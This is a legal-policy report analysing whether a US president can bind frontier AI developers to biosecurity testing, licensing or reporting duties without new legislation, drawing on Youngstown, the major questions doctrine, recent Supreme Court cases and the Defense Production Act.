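# Why binding federal rules for private AI developers may need an act of Congress, and what that means for AI biosecurity

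## What makes a government rule binding on a private company

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump invited AI developers to submit their most capable models to the government ahead of release, and added that the invitation creates no power to demand a license. A developer that turns the invitation down breaks no law. In the United States a president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but a private company has to obey only where the Constitution or a statute supplies the power. (A statute is a law that Congress has passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed over a veto.)

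In this report, a rule is binding if a company must follow it whether or not it agrees, and faces a legal penalty or court order if it doesn't. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the obvious candidates for binding rules are duties they might not take on voluntarily, such as testing a model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or withholding the model if it fails the test.

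### From Congress to an enforceable rule

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so any binding federal rule must rest on one of them. For AI, the important one is Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 Supreme Court case on compulsory health insurance (text from Open Casebook), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the persons and things in it, and any activity that substantially affects it. The last category is so wide that the Court has let Congress regulate a farmer who grew wheat for himself and his livestock, and a loan shark who preyed on a neighborhood butcher.

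A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in all fifty looks like an easy case compared with these. A developer that gives its model away could probably not escape regulation any more than the farmer could. Roberts found that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people who were doing nothing buy insurance. But frontier developers are already in business, and a duty to test a product before selling it would regulate something they already do. The Bill of Rights still applies, and a rule that forced a company to publish information might meet a free-speech objection. But there is not much doubt that Congress has the basic power to regulate these companies.

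Congress can write a duty straight into a statute. Often it instead gives an agency the power to work out the details, partly because the agency has the technical staff. What the agency then issues is a regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), from the research arm of Congress, lays out the usual steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, in which it must cite the legal authority it is relying on.
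2. It takes comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days, and has to review them.
3. It publishes the final rule, with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. With some exceptions, the rule cannot take effect for another 30 days.

For significant rules, a White House office also reviews the draft before each publication and checks that it fits the president's preferences. The comment and waiting periods alone take two months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments, and major rules usually take far longer. An agency can go straight to a final rule if the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and rules on grants, contracts and military or foreign affairs functions are exempt from the procedure.

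In a 1987 decision quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court held that a valid agency rule of this kind binds everyone "to the same extent as a congressional statute".

The government can then ask a court to make a company comply or pay a penalty, and the company can ask a court to throw the rule out. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that sets out the steps above, a court may vacate a rule that is arbitrary, violates a constitutional right, was issued without a required procedure, or exceeds the power Congress gave the agency.

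A federal agency's regulation binds private companies only if a statute gives the agency the power to issue it. If the Commerce Department required every frontier AI developer to test its models for dangerous biological capabilities, the developers' lawyers would first check whether the statute cited in the notice granted that power. If it did not, a court would strike down the rule, even if there were good evidence that the testing was needed.

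### Orders, guidance and promises

An executive order can start this process but cannot replace it. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that an order is not a law. A president uses it to announce the executive branch's policy goals and give directives to its officials. The people it binds are therefore those officials. Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins* likewise explains that orders govern federal employees directly and private citizens only indirectly, though sometimes in important ways. The June 2026 order follows this distinction closely, using "shall" for what cabinet secretaries must do and "would be able to" for developers' participation.

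A president can reach a private company indirectly by directing an official to use powers granted by statute. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal primer for Congress, gives the example of the meat industry during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on directing private industry for national defense, and told the Secretary of Agriculture to take all appropriate action under it to keep meat and poultry processors running. Any power the Secretary had over the processors came from Congress, and the order directed him to use it.

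Executive orders are quick to issue because they require few steps. Under a 1962 executive order by President John F. Kennedy, a draft goes to the White House budget office and then to the Attorney General, who checks its form and legality. There is no public comment period, and Richards notes that presidents have issued significant orders without following these steps at all. A company cannot challenge the president's own act under the Administrative Procedure Act, so it has to wait for an agency to carry out the order and then sue over the agency's action.

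Congress can also authorize an executive order after it has been issued. In 1923, President Warren Harding set aside a petroleum reserve in Alaska by executive order and included submerged land, which he may have had no statutory power to do. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1997 because Congress had ratified the order decades later, in the act that made Alaska a state. An administration would be unwise, however, to count on Congress ratifying an order later.

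The president can direct executive branch officials, but changing a statute takes an act of Congress. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, according to *Trump Administration*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's running list of presidential actions. He left unchanged the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had put into the United States Code, and asked his science adviser to propose legislative changes.

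Guidance is weaker still. An agency issues it to tell the public how it reads a statute (an interpretive rule) or how it plans to use its discretion (a policy statement), and can do so without notice and comment. ACUS's *Guidance Documents*, a bulletin from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says that guidance, unlike rules that have gone through notice and comment, does not legally bind members of the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* reports wide agreement that policy statements bind nobody, but less agreement about interpretive rules. Companies also have a practical reason to follow guidance, since it indicates how the agency is likely to enforce the underlying statute. That reason is much weaker where there is no underlying statute, as may be the case for much of frontier AI.

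A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct, perhaps under pressure from the White House. Breaking it can damage the company's reputation but carries no legal penalty unless the promise is also in a contract or the company's conduct violates another law, such as the law against deceiving consumers. A company that never made the promise has no obligation under it. For a safety rule, this may be the bigger weakness, because the least careful developer is also the least likely to sign.

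### Why states need no grant of power

A state can act unless the Constitution forbids it, while the federal government must first point to a power the Constitution gives it. Roberts explained in *NFIB v. Sebelius* that the states differ because the Constitution is not the source of their power. They have a general authority to govern, which lawyers call the police power, and they use it to punish crime, run schools and zone land. The Tenth Amendment confirms this by stating that powers not delegated to the United States "are reserved to the States respectively, or to the people" (GPO, *Tenth Amendment*, 2017).

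A state legislature can therefore impose duties on AI developers without authorization from Congress, as California's has done. State agencies and governors still need authority under their state's law. Congress can override a state law by passing a conflicting federal one, which is called preemption. A president generally cannot do this alone, as Bullock points out, because an executive order is not a law that can override a state's.

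### What "only Congress can regulate AI" might mean

Reporters and advocates often put the legal position in a single line. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR story on the June order, closes with one: any regulations on the technology "would have to come from Congress". There is a good deal of truth in this. But the line runs together at least three separate claims:

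- (a) The Constitution bars the president from regulating developers alone.
- (b) No existing statute clearly covers frontier AI.
- (c) Executive action is possible, but it is too short-lived to rely on.

Claim (a) is about constitutional law and rests on court decisions, above all *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills. The general principle is undisputed. The Congressional Research Service's other *Executive Orders* report states that the power to issue orders does not let a president carry out policies that the law does not otherwise authorize. Richards adds that few orders rest on the Constitution alone, particularly on domestic matters, and that those that draw on it often concern foreign relations or the military. The claim applies only when a president acts without a statute, so it is not an objection to orders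 that use power Congress has already granted.

Answering (b), whether Congress has granted it, requires reading the statutes one at a time. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the legal research group LawAI, did this while President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. People cite the memo for its conclusion that robust oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation". That is a fair citation if "oversight" is understood as LawAI meant it, as a comprehensive system to track and license the hardware for frontier models, their creation and their release. The memo also spent eleven sections on existing powers that might provide part of that oversight, and rated the Defense Production Act, export controls, funding conditions and consumer protection law among the more promising.

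One of those powers was already in use. Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to require certain developers to report on their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests, and LawAI traced the legal basis to the Defense Production Act. Critics called this unlawful. LawAI found their public arguments dubious, though it also thought the use of the Act was unusual by historical standards, and no one had yet challenged it in court. So (b) looks fairly safe as a statement about a full licensing system, but much shakier as a statement about a duty to send the government test results.

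Unlike the other claims, claim (c) assumes that some executive action is lawful and doubts only that it will last. The evidence is how later presidents have treated earlier orders. The usual example is Biden's order. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* recounts that Trump revoked it in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it, which is a short time for a safety regime to last. Such an order could still matter a great deal if the danger arrives while it is in force.

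These claims call for different remedies. If the problem is a gap in the statutes, Congress might close it by amending an old law, without writing a new code for AI. If the problem is only that orders expire with administrations, an agency with the right statutory power could put the same duty into a regulation, which a later administration would generally have to repeal through notice and comment. The constitutional objection is decisive only if a president has no statute to rely on, in which case a binding rule would require an act of Congress.

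### The biological risk

AI biosecurity means measures to stop AI systems from helping someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. LawAI listed the acquisition of biological weapons by terrorists or hostile states among the national security risks that frontier models may soon pose. One worry is that general-purpose models could give a novice help that used to require a trained colleague, such as explaining a laboratory method or diagnosing why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. They are probably more useful to people who already have the skills, and the fear is that such a person could design something more dangerous than anything found in nature. Neither kind of model produces a physical pathogen. Someone still has to make the DNA or RNA for a genetic design,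 and laboratories commonly order it from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer's identity, which can catch a dangerous order whether or not the customer used an AI model. Screening will not stop a person who gets a pathogen some other way or makes the DNA without a supplier. Frontier developers train the general-purpose models, university groups build many of the design tools and often publish them free, and DNA manufacturers fill the orders, so a statute that covers one of these groups may not cover the others.

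## How courts test a presidential order that regulates companies

Suppose a president ordered every frontier developer to test its models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and barred the release of any model that failed unless a federal office licensed it. A developer whose model failed could sue the official in charge of licensing and ask a court to block the order. The court would first ask whether the president needs a statute or can act on powers that the Constitution gives him directly. If he needs a statute, the court would decide whether the one he cites authorizes the order. If it does, the developer could still argue that Congress delegated more of its lawmaking power than the Constitution allows.

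### When a president needs a statute

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike after contract talks failed. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. A few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued Sawyer, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor on June 2 by six votes to three.

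Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The president's command of the armed forces did not let him take over private property at home to stop a labor dispute from halting production. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property, but it admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act, whose seizure procedure the government's lawyers thought too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman relied on his constitutional powers instead, so *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025), an article by a Pentagon official, is mistaken in treating the seizure as the Act's most famous use. The mistake makes *Youngstown* look like a ruling on how far the Act reaches.

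Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and courts now follow his separate opinion more than Black's. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president has his own constitutional powers plus any that Congress can delegate. A challenger will usually lose.
2. If Congress has neither authorized the action nor ruled it out, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", because both branches may have some power over the matter, or it may be unclear which of them does.
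3. If the action goes against what Congress has expressed or implied, the president can win only if the Constitution gives the power to him and denies it to Congress.

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress, because Congress had passed several laws on when the government could seize property and Truman had followed none of them.

Silence from Congress can help a president, but only in some fields. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Ronald Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. No statute authorized the suspension, but presidents had long settled such claims by agreement with foreign governments, and Congress had accepted the practice. Its silence supported a power that the president arguably already had. A president has no comparable power of his own over what American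 companies sell to American customers. The commerce clause gives that power to Congress, so congressional silence doesn't support a presidential order regulating those sales.

A presidential order is harder to defend in court if Congress has refused to authorize it than if Congress has never addressed the question. While writing the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, Congress rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures, and Justice Black counted this against Truman. A bill that dies in committee is much weaker evidence of opposition, because bills die for many reasons, including a belief that existing law is adequate, but courts cite dead bills anyway. A president who asked Congress for power to license AI models, failed to get it and then went ahead would probably be in a worse legal position than one who had never asked.

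### Reading the statute

Most presidents who want to regulate companies cite a statute, so the dispute is usually about what the statute means. For forty years, the executive branch had an advantage because *Chevron* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held for a long time. If Congress has left a choice to the agency, judges must respect that, but they decide the limits of the agency's discretion.

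Strictly, *Loper Bright* is about agencies, because it interprets the Administrative Procedure Act. That distinction would not help the president much with the licensing order, since an agency would have to run the licensing. Courts may have more room to defer to the executive on foreign relations and national security. Ward cites the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who expects the end of *Chevron* to cause only "ripples" in those areas, because judges have practical reasons to listen to the executive. But Ward doubts that the prospect of a judge sympathetic to the executive would stop a company from suing over a compulsory order worth billions of dollars.

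Under the major questions doctrine, if the executive claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance, courts demand clear authorization from Congress, and even a good argument from the statute's words isn't enough. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, Chief Justice Roberts reviewed the main precedents. Four of them, decided between 2021 and 2023, show how the doctrine works, and the executive lost each by six votes to three.

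*Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) is the case closest to biosecurity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords in counties with high levels of infection from evicting many tenants who could not pay. The agency relied on a 1944 statute that lets it issue regulations necessary to prevent the spread of communicable diseases. The Court blocked the ban. It did not deny that evictions could spread the virus, but it read the statute's examples, such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, to mean that the statute covers measures that act on the disease directly. The CDC had never used the statute for anything like a national housing policy, and Congress had passed its own short eviction ban and let it expire.

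*NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) concerned an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that covered 84 million people. It told employers with at least 100 workers to make them get vaccinated against COVID-19, or else wear masks and take a weekly test. The agency's statute is about safe and healthful working conditions, and the Court said that people faced COVID-19 everywhere, including at home and at ball games. It accepted that the agency could regulate special workplace risks, such as those to researchers who handle the virus. A biosafety rule for laboratories would therefore have been much easier to defend in court than a public health rule for nearly every large employer.

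The Environmental Protection Agency lost *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) over its 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act required the agency to set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had mostly based earlier limits under that provision on cleaner equipment at each plant, but it based the 2015 limits on shifting the whole grid from coal toward gas, wind and solar. Chief Justice Roberts conceded that this could be called a "system", but he refused to find so much power in a little-used provision, particularly after Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programs.

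*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a 2003 statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student loan programs in a national emergency. The Secretary used it to cancel about $430 billion of debt, whereas earlier secretaries had used it for modest procedural changes. The government argued that an emergency statute should be read generously because its purpose is to deal with unforeseen events, but the Court disagreed.

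Ward notes that the Court described the loan program as ten times the size of what had been enough for a major question in the eviction case, which suggests a threshold of around $50 billion. He admits that this greatly oversimplifies the test. The vaccine decision, for instance, depended more on how many people the rule affected and how new it was than on its cost.

Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed four clues for telling whether a statute is clear enough, and he applied them again in *Learning Resources*. He asks whether the executive is using an old statute in a new way, how earlier administrations read it, whether the power fits the official's expertise, and whether the wording is oblique or very general. An agency with relevant expertise can still lose. The Food and Drug Administration is expert in drugs, and nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug, but in 2000 the Court held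 that the agency could not regulate tobacco.

### The tariff case

All four of those cases involved agencies, but in *Learning Resources*, decided on February 20, 2026, President Trump had acted in his own name. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign economic threats, to impose tariffs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, he put tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 percent. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

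The Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The statute lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property and lists other powers, such as blocking and prohibiting it, but Roberts observed that the list mentions neither tariffs nor duties. Congress has used explicit words to delegate tariff powers in other statutes and has usually set limits, such as a 15 percent cap and a 150-day deadline in one statute. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. No president had used IEEPA for a tariff in nearly fifty years.

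Six justices joined that reading of the text. Only three of them also relied on the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | View of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and clear authorization is missing |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary here, since ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

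No majority opinion applies the major questions doctrine to a president. Four opinions embrace the doctrine in different ways, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law professors' blog. Amar and Mazzone (2026), in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*, suggest that the justices' argument over the doctrine's legitimacy and scope may be the most lasting part of the case.

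The justices who relied on the doctrine also disagree about how clear Congress must be. Justice Amy Coney Barrett would let context show that Congress meant to grant a large power. She gives the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. Most people would say the babysitter went beyond that instruction by taking them to an amusement park for two days, but the trip might be fine if the parent had left park tickets on the counter. As Barrett reads him, Gorsuch requires Congress to refer precisely to any major power it gives away. He denies that he requires particular words, and wrote in the tariff case that "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff".

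This disagreement could matter for AI. Suppose a statute gave the president broad power over threats to national defense, and Congress later funded an office under that statute to test AI models for biological risks. Barrett might treat the funding as a clue that the statute covers such risks, while Gorsuch would probably still look for words in the statute about licensing or withholding products.

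The tariff decision also has limits. The Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to "regulate" imports, and much of its reasoning depends on the special place of taxation in the Constitution. A licensing requirement is not a tax and is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by regulation, so an administration that lost the tariff case could still argue that other statutes with the word "regulate" allow it to require licenses.

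### Whether the doctrine applies to presidents and to national security

In lawsuits over President Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors, lower courts had already split over whether the doctrine covers a president's own decisions. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California held that it does not, but later vacated the ruling because the mandate had ended.

The best argument for exempting the president is that he is elected. One worry behind the doctrine is that unelected agency officials will use an old statute to justify making the country's biggest decisions. That worry is weaker for a president, who has to defend his decisions in public. Congress also acts deliberately when it names him in an emergency statute. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* quotes Judge Richard Taranto, who called IEEPA an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad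 emergency authority" in his appeals court dissent in the tariff case. On this view, a judge who demands more detail defeats the purpose of the statute, since Congress can't list the details of an emergency that hasn't happened yet.

Gorsuch disagreed, arguing that the doctrine protects Congress's power, so it should not matter which part of the executive branch is taking it. Agencies already answer to the president. If the doctrine did not apply to him, he could sign an order himself whenever a court was likely to block the same rule from an agency. Gorsuch's stronger point, which I think is the decisive one for many judges, is about vetoes.

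If a court reads an unclear statute as giving the president a power that Congress may never have meant to grant, Congress can take it back only by passing a new law. The president will want to veto that law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

Emergencies do not make this any safer. Roberts quoted Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis.

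The argument that the major questions doctrine applies to the president now looks stronger than the argument that he is exempt. Three justices have applied it to a president. According to Gorsuch, the three dissenters also accepted that Trump had to show clear authorization, and the exception they proposed was for foreign affairs, regardless of who in the executive branch is acting.

That exception raises the more serious question for an order about biological weapons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's colleagues describe him as arguing that Congress often means to give presidents wide flexibility in foreign affairs and national security, so judges should not presume the opposite. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and the Court held that this allowed the president to detain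 enemy fighters, although the statute did not mention detention.

Gorsuch answered that detention is a normal part of war, and that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. He would relax the doctrine only if the president has constitutional power of his own over the matter. He argued that Kavanaugh's version would depend on the president's purpose, and that almost any large problem has a foreign side. Climate change may cause mass migration and the collapse of states, and COVID-19 was a global pandemic, yet the Court applied the doctrine in cases about both.

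An AI-assisted biological attack is a national security threat, but the licensing order would govern American companies that release products to the American public. The doctrine would apply in full under Gorsuch's approach, because the president has no independent power over such sales, but it might not under Kavanaugh's. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs but left some room for one involving other powers. The government could therefore argue for an exception here, but it would need at least two more votes.

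### How much Congress can give away

Even if a statute clearly grants the power, a challenger can still attack the statute itself. The Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not transfer that power. It may let others fill in the details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to pass, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for giving the executive too much lawmaking power.

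Some justices would like to make the test stricter, and many lawyers expected them to try in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case was about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission. The challengers argued that Congress had handed over its taxing power without limit. The Court upheld the scheme six to three. Justice Elena Kagan found limits in the statute, which describes the services the fund may support and requires that the money be enough for that purpose. She also repeated an older principle that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole economy.

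The nondelegation and major questions doctrines are related. *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine*, a history by the law firm Hunton, notes that Justice Gorsuch in 2019 described the major questions doctrine as serving the rule that Congress may not transfer its legislative power. But the remedies are very different. Congress can pass a clearer statute if a court finds that the existing one did not clearly grant a power, but it has to make more of the decisions itself if the court finds that it gave away too much.

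Justice Clarence Thomas took a more permissive view of delegation in the tariff case, but it would not help with domestic AI licensing. He argued that the limit on delegation applies only to rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property, and that importing goods is a privilege. Gorsuch reads that opinion as still barring Congress from freely handing over some powers, including the regulation of interstate commerce.

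### The licensing order in court

If the licensing order cites no statute, the president's lawyers could point to his command of the armed forces and his duty to defend the country against biological attack. Truman's lawyers made similar arguments during an actual war and lost. The president's lawyers could also argue that Congress has left the matter open, since it has not prohibited the licensing of AI models. But the order, like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, controls what private companies do with their property at home. The president has no power of his own to do that, so the order needs a statute. His position would be weaker still if Congress had voted down a licensing amendment while passing a milder AI law.

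If the order relied on the 1944 public health statute from the eviction case, a court could reject it at this point under *Loper Bright*, just by reading the statute. Read alone, the power to issue regulations necessary to prevent the spread of disease could cover a license requirement, because a model that gives a novice instructions for growing a pathogen could contribute to an epidemic, and a license requirement might prevent that. But the Court has already read those words to mean measures that act on disease directly. Between the release of a model and an outbreak, someone has to misuse the model, obtain the materials, make the pathogen and spread it, which is a longer chain than the one from eviction to infection.

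A statute with broad language about national defense would give the government a better textual argument, and then the major questions doctrine would matter more. Gorsuch's four clues mostly favor the developer:

- No president has used an old statute to license the domestic release of general-purpose AI models.
- The developer could cite Trump's own June 2026 order, which disclaims any power to demand a license. This is fairly weak evidence, as a president can decline to create a requirement without deciding what every statute allows.
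- Expertise could favor the government, if the licensing office is good at assessing biological weapons.
- General words about defense do not mention software or licenses for releasing it.

The government would also say the order is too small to raise a major question. Perhaps only a few models a year would fail the test, and testing them would cost a tiny fraction of $430 billion. The developer would describe the power more broadly, as deciding which general-purpose AI systems Americans may use for medicine, programming and everything else. That is closer to how Roberts approached the tariffs. He considered both the rates Trump had set and the power Trump claimed to set any rate on any product for any length of time.

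Even a statute that mentions licenses might not be enough to support the order. Gorsuch cites an 1857 Alabama case in which the town of Cahaba, which had express power to license liquor sellers, charged $1,000 for a license. The court held that the fee amounted to a ban, and that a power to license did not include a power to prohibit. A developer could make the same argument if the federal office refused nearly every application.

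The Supreme Court would probably strike down the order. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would look for clear authorization from Congress and not find it. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito voted against the executive in all four agency cases, so the president would have to convince them that this case was really about foreign affairs. Kagan and Justice Sonia Sotomayor might be more open to the order, since they read the health and safety statutes broadly in their dissents. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also concluded that government approval of model releases would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine.

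If Congress passed a clear licensing statute, the nondelegation doctrine would be a smaller obstacle. In 1943 the Court upheld a system that let an agency grant broadcasting licenses according to the "public interest". A statute that required the office to license a model unless the model gave substantial help in making certain pathogens would be much more specific. It might satisfy even Gorsuch, who thinks Congress should set the policy and leave the executive to find facts and fill in details. The developer might still challenge the rules under the First Amendment or because of how the office made them.

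An order that courts eventually strike down can still bind companies in the meantime. How long it does so depends largely on whether judges suspend it during the case. The Supreme Court blocked the eviction ban about three weeks after the CDC issued it, but companies paid Trump's tariffs for roughly a year. Delay can also hurt the government. Ward argues that an urgent program that spends years in court has failed even if the government wins.

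### If the order requires only a report

If the president dropped the license requirement, developers would still have to run the biological-risk test and send the government the result, but they could release the model whatever the result was.

The president still needs a statute to make private companies hand over information, because he has no general constitutional power to do so. *Youngstown* applies to small demands as well as large ones, so an order that cited only the Constitution would fail just as the licensing order did.

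The result depends on how the court reads the statute. Congress has passed laws that expressly let the executive collect information from companies, including the section of the Defense Production Act behind Biden's reporting rule. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would still decide for itself whether the statute covers AI test results. It would also decide whether a power to obtain information includes a power to make a company run a test it would not otherwise run. The government would be more likely to win if it asked only for the results of tests that developers already run.

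The major questions doctrine is also less of a threat, because the government would not be deciding which products reach the market, and agencies have long surveyed industry. The developer could reply that those surveys were mostly snapshots, while Biden's rule, as LawAI pointed out, called for reports indefinitely. That makes the power somewhat new, but it is still much less sweeping than cancelling debts or closing coal plants. The nondelegation doctrine would not be much of a problem either, provided that the statute limits what the government may ask for and why.

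The details of the order could undo these advantages. If developers had to report ninety days before release and wait for a reply, a court might treat the report as a license, because the government would in effect be holding their products back. A report due on the day of release avoids that problem. But if the developer lets anyone download the model, the government would learn of the danger only after people had copies that nobody could recall.

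## The Defense Production Act as a basis for AI rules

A president has imposed a reporting duty like this on frontier developers once. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require certain AI companies to report to the government. The only statute it cited for the duty was the Defense Production Act.

The Act dates from the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles remain in force. Title I lets the president prioritize government contracts and ration materials, Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains various other powers, including one to collect information. The order did not name the provision it relied on. LawAI inferred from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that it relied mainly on section 705, the power to collect information.

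### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models, roughly, as large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security. Its first example was a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

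A developer can't easily apply that definition before its model exists, so the order also set thresholds based on the computing power used in training, which would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A company had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, one thousandth as much. Biological design tools are usually far smaller than general-purpose models, so most would have fallen below a single threshold set for the largest systems. But the reporting duty applied to companies, and it did not obviously cover a university group that trained such a tool.

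Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House subcommittee, and LawAI both list what the companies had to send:

- their current and planned training runs, and the security measures that protected them
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it), and how the company guarded them
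- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and any steps the company took to improve those results

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

The red-team tests were supposed to follow federal guidance that did not exist yet. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on a list of dangers, including whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop or acquire. The order did not expressly require a company that had run no such test to start, but critics read it that way. Chilson quotes a letter in which twenty state attorneys general complained that companies would have to conduct tests based on federal regulations.

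By January 29, 2024, the department was already announcing on social media that it had begun to require reports, "especially AI safety test results", though LawAI found no public details of what it had asked for or from whom. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to require quarterly reports. It had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

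### Why section 705 was an unusual basis

Section 705 lets the president require reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department. The phrase "or otherwise" is probably why the department could start collecting reports eight months before it proposed a rule.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. In February 2022, for example, it finished a study of supply chains for American information and communications technology. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and the bureau announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry, which looks like the same kind of survey. The bureau last assessed the American AI industry in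 1994.

These surveys cover what an industry can make and where its supplies might run short. The duty Biden imposed had no end date, and it also covered what a product might do in the wrong hands. Critics pay less attention to this second difference than to the open-ended schedule, although it was probably harder for the government to defend. Factory capacity obviously affects whether the military can get what it needs, but the connection is much less obvious for a chatbot's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen.

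When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. LawAI also cites this remark as evidence that Biden's use of the section was aggressive by historical standards. But Bush was objecting to the ordinary surveys, which now seem unremarkable, so his remark might equally suggest that use of section 705 can expand considerably without a court stopping it.

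### The arguments about the reporting duty

Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, argued that the Act is an emergency power and that there was no emergency. Chilson's reasons were that AI had been advancing for decades, the United States was ahead, and the harms listed in the order, such as fraud and discrimination, were ordinary subjects for legislation. LawAI considers this argument legally dubious, and the Act's statement of purpose supports LawAI's view because it covers defense requirements in peacetime as well as in national emergencies. A bill now before the House would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which would have little point if the Act already contained that limit.

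He also argued that the president could not step in while Congress was considering the subject, and cited a count of 78 active AI bills. This argument is fairly weak because pending bills don't repeal an existing statute, so it works only if the Act doesn't cover the reports.

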